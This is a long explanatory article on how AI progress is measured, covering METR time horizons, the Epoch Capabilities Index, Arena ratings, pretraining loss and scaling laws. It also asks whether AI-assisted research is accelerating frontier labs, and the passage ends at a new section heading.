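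Slow workers would not change the doubling time, however, if they were equally slow on every task. If the contractors took twice as long as they should have, the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would both be double their true length, and the ratio between them would still be right. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and used estimates for the other 26. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that consistently misjudging those long tasks would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

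An independent analysis supports METR's trend, but also its critics' doubts about the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If the timings were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short.

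Some of METR's choices made the models look worse than they are. METR left out people who failed at a task, even though they had usually spent a long time on it. Counting them raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its better workers. If it did, its time estimates for the long tasks are too low, and the models have improved faster than the chart shows.

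### Does human time measure difficulty?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, praises the care METR put into its tasks but rejects the idea of rating a problem by how long a person takes to solve it. People can count the coffee mugs in a picture within seconds and need days to write a payments program, but the program may be easier for a model. Marcus particularly criticized social media posts that used the chart to predict that AI would soon handle most hour-long mental tasks, when models still had trouble circling the letter r in "strawberry".

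Marcus is right that human time doesn't work as a scale for all tasks. METR researchers found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. In the January note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Even in programming, the time a task takes people doesn't always predict whether models succeed. OpenAI compared models on freelance coding jobs and found that their success was unrelated to the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes. METR's author admits not knowing why.

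Among METR's own tasks, the time humans need predicts how difficult a task is for models, though unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that could do three-minute tasks needed little improvement to do half-hour ones. Going from half an hour to five hours, also a tenfold increase, was much harder.

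Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon in the table rose about seventeenfold, from 3.5 minutes to an hour, mostly in the range where increases are easier. The next seventeenfold rise, from 1 hour to 17, required a larger gain in ability but took less time.

### How wide are the error bars?

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random selection from its own tasks and results and refits the curve, then takes the middle 95 percent of the answers. For a strong model the upper limit is very loose, because few of the tasks are hard enough to make it fail. If a selection leaves out several of those, the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50 percent until far beyond the longest task.

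At four months per doubling, the range from 5 to 66 hours covers more than a year of progress. The chart therefore can't reliably show which of two rival models is slightly ahead, although news reports often use it that way. METR's author says "we mean those error bars" and that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable than the intervals suggest, because different models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

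METR's main defence is that the trend covers so wide a range that large errors hardly matter. The increase from GPT-2's two seconds to 27 hours is a factor of nearly 50,000, or 15.6 doublings in 93 months, which is one every six months. If the 27 hours were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time would be between 5.6 and 6.4 months. This defence is good for the period since 2019 but weaker for the last year or two. Over 20 months, as calculated earlier, the same error gives a doubling time between 3.5 and 5.3 months.

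### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's figures come from one set of tasks, mostly in programming. The ECI draws on many benchmarks, including ones in mathematics and science. A plain average of the scores wouldn't work, because no model has taken every test and a model that took only the easy ones would come out on top. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer follows the formula

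P(correct) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the model's ability, *b* for the difficulty of the test, and *a* for how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can still go on one scale, provided that a chain of other models and tests links them.

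The formula alone does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every *a*. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 determines the zero and the unit. GPT-4, from 2023, scores a few points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5, and companies have since released newer models.

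To see what the points mean, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1. The formula predicts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet will get 12 percent of the questions right, GPT-5 will get 50 percent and Claude Fable 5 will get 78 percent. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130, GPT-5 would score 88 percent and Claude Fable 5 would score 96 percent. The 12.5-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 therefore adds 28 percentage points on the harder benchmark but only 8 on the easier one. Raw scores understate progress when models already get most of the questions right, and the index corrects for this.

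GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 ten months later. The 12.5-point gain between them is equivalent to 15 points a year. Other estimates are close. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about OpenAI's research, reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

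The index has no human reference point, so 15 points a year does not by itself show how quickly chatbots are gaining on people. Naam roughly estimates that, among the models METR has tested, the 80 percent time horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, close to the estimate from METR's 50 percent horizons.

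The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the conversion comes from METR's results. Both measures also depend heavily on the kinds of task that companies can use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, which uses the index as one of four measures of progress, warns that improvement may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Arena ratings

Arena measures what people like. A visitor types any request, two anonymous chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which chatbots they were. From a very large number of votes, the site calculates ratings on a scale like the one chess players use. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one chatbot will beat the other:

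P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Chatbots with equal ratings each win half the time. A chatbot with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the votes, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91 percent. As with the ECI, only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every rating would not change the predictions. Progress is measured by how often a new chatbot beats an old one.

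Rating chatbots by visitors' votes has an advantage over fixed benchmarks, because visitors keep bringing new questions of their own and no company can train on the exact test. But a vote records the answer a visitor preferred, even if it is wrong. Someone who asks for a proof and can't follow it has to choose whichever looks more convincing, so a confident, well-presented mistake can beat a correct answer in clumsy prose. If both chatbots know the answer, as with the capital of France, the vote depends on style or chance, and an improvement in mathematics makes no difference. As chatbots get better, more of the questions people ordinarily ask become easy for them, so the ratings of strong chatbots can bunch together while their abilities continue to diverge.

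Arena compares only chatbots, so its ratings can show that visitors prefer this year's chatbots to last year's, but not whether they would prefer a chatbot's answer to one from a doctor or lawyer. Adding people would be awkward because a human expert might need an afternoon to write what a chatbot produces in seconds, so visitors would immediately know which was which.

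## Is their progress speeding up or slowing down?

The same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Epoch AI's index has lately risen by about 15 points a year, and by Naam's rough conversion every five points double the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. If both figures hold, a model's horizon after *t* years is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(15*t*/5) = *H*₀ × 8^*t*

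where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start. A one-hour horizon grows to 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. On the index each year brings 15 points, so progress is steady. In hours, the first year brings 7 and the second brings 56. The models are the same in both descriptions, so a claim that AI is accelerating means little unless it names its yardstick.

Researchers usually plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a constant doubling time counts as steady progress and only a shrinking one counts as acceleration. On the index, acceleration means gaining more points per year.

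This convention is useful but somewhat arbitrary. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect time horizons to bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale. A model that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months, so horizons could rise sharply while the underlying skill improved at its old pace. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do. A quirk of measurement could therefore bend the index and the time horizon at the same moment, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

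### The speed-up of 2024

On both scales, progress got faster in 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April, and that time horizons began to grow 40 percent faster in October. The first reasoning models appeared in September. They could still have caused the speedup dated to April, because a trend line with a single bend has to steepen before a sudden jump in order to fit it.

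In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a stricter test on four measures: its index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data. It fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and older ones, and a third allowed one bend. The other five keep getting steeper, from a curve that bends very gently to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date.

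A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, even when it is only following noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the index, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve missed those released in the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one model to the data each time, moving towards the present. It also checked whether leaving out any one result would change which curve predicted best, and whether companies' more frequent releases were making progress look faster than it was.

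A single straight line fit the index, the time horizons and the mathematics benchmarks clearly worse than the alternatives did. The best fit was a pair of lines, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrive and then improvement two to three times as fast as that of the older kind of model.

Several of the steepening curves also predicted well. The pair of lines implies that progress sped up once, around the end of 2024, and has kept to the new speed since, while a steepening curve implies that it is still accelerating. Epoch AI couldn't tell from its data which was right. It also couldn't isolate the cause of the speedup, because within a few months companies had expanded reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and started using more computing power on each answer.

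Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted results best. One possible reason is that companies have not aimed their training at WeirdML's conditions of five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Another is that Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of speed hard to detect.

The three accelerating measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which companies have worked hard on and where a computer can check the answers. For that reason, Epoch AI is cautious about tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML, the exception, is a programming benchmark with automatic scoring, so if its steady trend is real, progress did not speed up even on some tasks that a computer can check.

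### Did progress speed up again?

Early in 2026 many people thought they saw a second speed-up. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months before. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months, it would have grown by a factor of only 1.4 in that time. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that Lee concluded in April that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real.

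METR's later results on harder tasks don't show a clear second speed-up either. Its November estimate, about 110 days per doubling, is between its January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Horizons are growing much faster than the seven-month doubling METR first reported, but most of that speed-up had happened by 2025.

The best evidence for a second speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff worked for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power,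 headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler claim, that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Most of METR's comparison period came after reasoning models arrived, so the doubling would be on top of the 2024 speed-up.

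Some of the evidence comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a sudden jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. An earlier estimate, made before the newest internal models, was about 1.7.

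The 1.9 figure depends on how METR did the calculation. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The content of the index may also matter. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, where advanced mathematics drives more of the growth at the top. Anthropic has concentrated on agent tasks, so its own index may show its fastest progress.

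METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed and AI supplies 80 percent of the gain, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

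Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months before. METR found such answers hard to interpret. Even if they are accurate, individual output rose twelvefold while the pace of model improvement only doubled, so most of the extra work either wasn't needed or was held up by something else.

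Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its conclusions depended on them. It says the hidden evidence supports a doubling, but acknowledges that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

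### Steadier progress at Google and OpenAI

By contrast, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had climbed at a constant rate, and people still had to guide or add to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational effort.

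A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, gave AI more credit, calling its part in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He and the October report could both be right. If research keeps getting harder, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to stay on its old trend.

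OpenAI's internal version of the index falls between the two companies' results. It rises 16.4 points a year, about 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's own estimate, which is a small difference given that the two indexes may not contain the same tests. The companies may also differ less than their figures do. Each chose its own benchmarks and comparison period, and an index with more agent tasks will show more acceleration if agents have improved fastest.

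Progress on real work may be slower than on any of these indexes. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of research tasks its models could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. This is evidence against a rapid acceleration in useful work at OpenAI, though four months is a short time to measure a trend.

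### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is a very different yardstick, because it describes the raw language model before reinforcement learning and involves no questions or marking. Researchers take text that the model has not seen and let it assign probabilities to each next token. They record the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and average the negative logarithms:

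loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 adds 0 to the sum, 0.9 adds 0.11, and 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add a lot.

Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of minus the loss converts a loss back into a probability. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 0.40 on average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 0.47. The average here is the geometric mean, which falls sharply if the model gives even a few right tokens a tiny probability. These conversions assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning. With logarithms to base 2, the same losses would mean 0.53 and 0.59.

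The gain from 0.40 to 0.47 is larger than it sounds because it applies to every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the better model gives the actual passage a probability about three million (*e*¹⁵) times higher. Predicting the next token can also require skills beyond language. To predict the last line of a calculation reliably, a model has to be able to do the calculation.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1.

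### A steep fall in 2026

Companies had long kept these figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's past figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. OpenAI measured loss on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76.

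*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure can mislead, because the old rate averages a fast year and a long flat stretch. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, and GPT-4, released a year later. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released nearly three years after GPT-4 at the end of 2025, had scarcely lower loss, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. The recent fall is only about twice as fast as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

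Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites OpenAI's figures to support his view that pretraining had not stopped producing gains. The figures do show that the flat stretch ended, but they also show that OpenAI did go through one, and that most of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small. The choice of test text could also matter. Pachocki cautions that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models trained on. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI's newest models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on code could have fallen faster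 than their loss on ordinary writing.

Another possible distortion comes from the way models divide text into tokens. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a new system with a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to guess. Suppose a file takes 100 tokens under the old system, at a loss of 0.90 per token, and 95 under the new. A model that predicts the whole file equally well would now have a loss of 0.95 per token. If OpenAI hasn't corrected for this, its graph understates the progress made around 2024 and makes the bend look sharper. The change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 if the recent models all divide text in the same way.

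Running different companies' models on the same test would remove some of these doubts, and Microsoft has tried this. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same held-out code, divided into the same tokens. The model's loss was 0.819 per token, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead, to compare companies that divide text differently.

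Pachocki credits the 2026 fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR, however, credited AI with most of the speed-up at Anthropic. The companies may differ, and Pachocki says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. He also expects loss to become harder to interpret. Some text is unpredictable, so loss has a lower limit, but nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, the curve will flatten even if each small drop brings a larger gain in ability.

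### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December, which also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own text in its own units (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

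The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The figures are scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit based on loss alone would have applied to the weaker model first. The pattern was similar but smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also expects that once a limit depends on loss, companies will find ways to lower or raise their models' loss without changing what the models can do.

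Pachocki agrees that reasoning improves a model without lowering its loss. He thinks loss is still worth tracking because lower loss has repeatedly brought abilities that nobody had predicted. He and Kaplan disagree mainly about how useful loss is as a limit. Both positions imply that models can improve rapidly while their loss stays flat, as they did at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't measure. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so he could measure their loss himself. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web pages. He doubts that it applies neatly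 to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, about half of recent progress would have continued without any improvement in loss, and a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement would produce a much smaller acceleration in what chatbots can do.

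## What could keep progress fast, and what could slow it?

Pretraining loss falls when a developer uses more computing power or uses it more efficiently. The rest of the progress, about half by Ivanov's estimate, comes from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. AI now does part of the research behind all of these, so progress could speed up further progress. Shortages of chips, electricity, money or text could slow it, and so could the companies themselves.

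### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from the computing power used to train it. A common form is

loss = *F* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. *F* is the floor, the loss that remains however large the run. Researchers estimate *F*, *a* and *b* from small runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of larger ones.

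The table uses invented values for the floor (0.60) and *a* (0.40), and a realistic value for *b* (0.15). It shows computing power as a multiple of the first model's.

| Computing power | Loss | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29 percent of the loss above the floor. The first step in the table takes 9 extra units of computing power, while the last takes 9,000 and reduces the loss by a third as much. If computing power grew fourfold every year, each year's fall in loss would be about a fifth smaller than the one before.

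*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made these formulas famous. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected an important detail by showing that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, beat a network four times its size that had taken about the same computing power to train. The exponent of 0.15 is close to what the 2022 formula implies.

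Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its abilities. Pachocki of OpenAI expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what those abilities will be.

The laws also make OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration in 2026 surprising, since steady growth in computing power should bring smaller and smaller falls in loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a quick succession of larger and larger runs. gw does not claim to have proved this, but treats it as the default explanation. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is used up.

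### Better algorithms

A better algorithm reaches the same loss with less computing power, so it has the same effect as buying more chips. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on a fixed set of eight chips. METR (2026) counted 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, which cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Muon, a method for adjusting a network's numbers that a contestant invented for the speedrun, has since become widely used.

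Much of the early improvement came from copying existing techniques. Later records increasingly depended on new ideas, and METR estimates that an invented change took about eight times as much human effort as a copied one for the same gain in speed.

Better methods also seem to have contributed a great deal to frontier models. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵. Most of those Claude models therefore used at most about five times GPT-4's computing power, an increase that would have produced only a modest gain under the scaling law alone.

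### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

According to Pachocki, pretraining creates latent abilities that later training draws out. A model that has read thousands of proofs may have learned enough to write one but not do so reliably, and rewarding correct proofs makes it use what it has learned. Reinforcement learning could produce fast gains from 2024 partly because it began as a small share of the total cost, so companies could expand it many times over without buying many more chips.

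That advantage runs out. Suppose pretraining takes 99 units of computing power and reinforcement learning takes 1. Expanding reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 100 to 109, an increase of only 9%. A second tenfold expansion raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's supply of chips.

On this reasoning, some forecasters predicted early in 2026 that time horizons would return to doubling every seven months in late 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no sign of that yet. But a trend line fitted to many models responds slowly to recent changes, and the slowdown could still come in 2027.

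### Longer reasoning

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation on a hard question. It can also refer back to partial results. Developers can increase the calculation further by allowing longer reasoning, or by having the model try several solutions and choose one. A company pays to train a model once, but this extra calculation adds to the cost of every answer.

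Toby Ord has asked whether rising spending accounts for some of the progress on METR's chart. He reasons that if horizons triple each year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the cost of AI relative to a person stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the newest models become less competitive with people even though their horizons are longer.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's data to test whether heavier spending caused the growth in AI time horizons. It divided the cost of the AI's successful attempts by the cost of a person doing the same task. At each frontier model's 50 percent horizon, the ratio had not increased. When Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months, barely slower than without the cap. For a four-hour task at $100 an hour, that cap would be $12.50. Heavier spending might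 lengthen horizons further, but on this evidence it did not cause the trend.

### AI that does AI research

Developers increasingly use AI to build its successors. This could create a feedback loop in which better models do more research and so produce still better models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason.

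Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. METR uses a model from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *R* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *R* is research effort and *β* measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive *β*, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If AI did the research and effort rose in proportion to *A*, the growth rate would be proportional to *A*^(1−*β*). Each time efficiency doubled, the growth rate would double if *β* were 0, stay constant if *β* were 1 and halve if *β* were 2.

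METR found that a 1 percent gain on NanoGPT took about the same human effort when training lasted three minutes as when it lasted a minute and a half, which puts *β* near zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. The effort figures are also rough, because they come from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates based on the submitted code.

Critics of the feedback argument focus on *R*. Effort can't rise in proportion to *A* if people still have to do part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 percent of it ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed five times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

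The limit on how much research can speed up rises if AI takes over more of the work. If AI makes 95 percent of the work ten times faster, research goes 6.9 times faster. This figure is based on the assumption that no amount of the faster work can replace the slow part, but a team might run hundreds of extra experiments instead of carefully choosing one. But experiments need chips, and faster researchers who share the same chips end up waiting for them.

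OpenAI's data suggest that people still do the slow part of its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes researchers running several agents at once, with 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. The agents rarely did high-level planning. In more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' work. In the 100-day example, the human share of the time grows from 20 percent to 71 percent.

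### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR tried to measure directly how much an AI agent is worth as a researcher. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on a smaller budget, and the human on a larger one. METR assumes that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then run short of ideas, as they did in earlier tests.

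To find out how much work people put in, METR interviewed two leading NanoGPT contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each submission. Both methods suggested that each 1 percent cut in training time took roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. To test AI, METR started six models from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and gave each up to $10,000 for chips and model use over five days. It then reran their solutions many times, because training times vary and a faster run can be due to chance.

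GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements beyond noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, whereas $10,000 of human work should cut it by about 4 percent. Volunteers put an estimated $250,000 worth of labour into the whole contest, so METR concluded that agents working alone had made little difference to it.

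The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas good enough to adopt, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data was a clear exception. Other ideas, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish, were shortcuts that would probably fail outside the contest.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1 percent gain costs a person. If it costs $1,000, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's set-up also wasted money, since the agents ran so many experiments that chips made up 70 to 90 percent of most bills. Reducing this waste would not have changed the largest gain they found by much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol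 or Claude Opus 5, all of which came out before or around the time of the report.

These modest results and METR's later judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic could both be true. The July test covered older models working alone on a problem that people had already heavily optimised, while Anthropic's staff were working with stronger internal models on every part of development.

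In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause for Anthropic's speed-up. On Epoch AI's index, the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's speed-up may simply have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's. That would be a one-time increase in speed, with no reason to expect another. The cause remains uncertain because the data for individual companies are sparse and METR saw internal evidence that outsiders can't. It matters a great deal for forecasts, because a feedback loop could keep accelerating progress.

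### Chips, power, money and text

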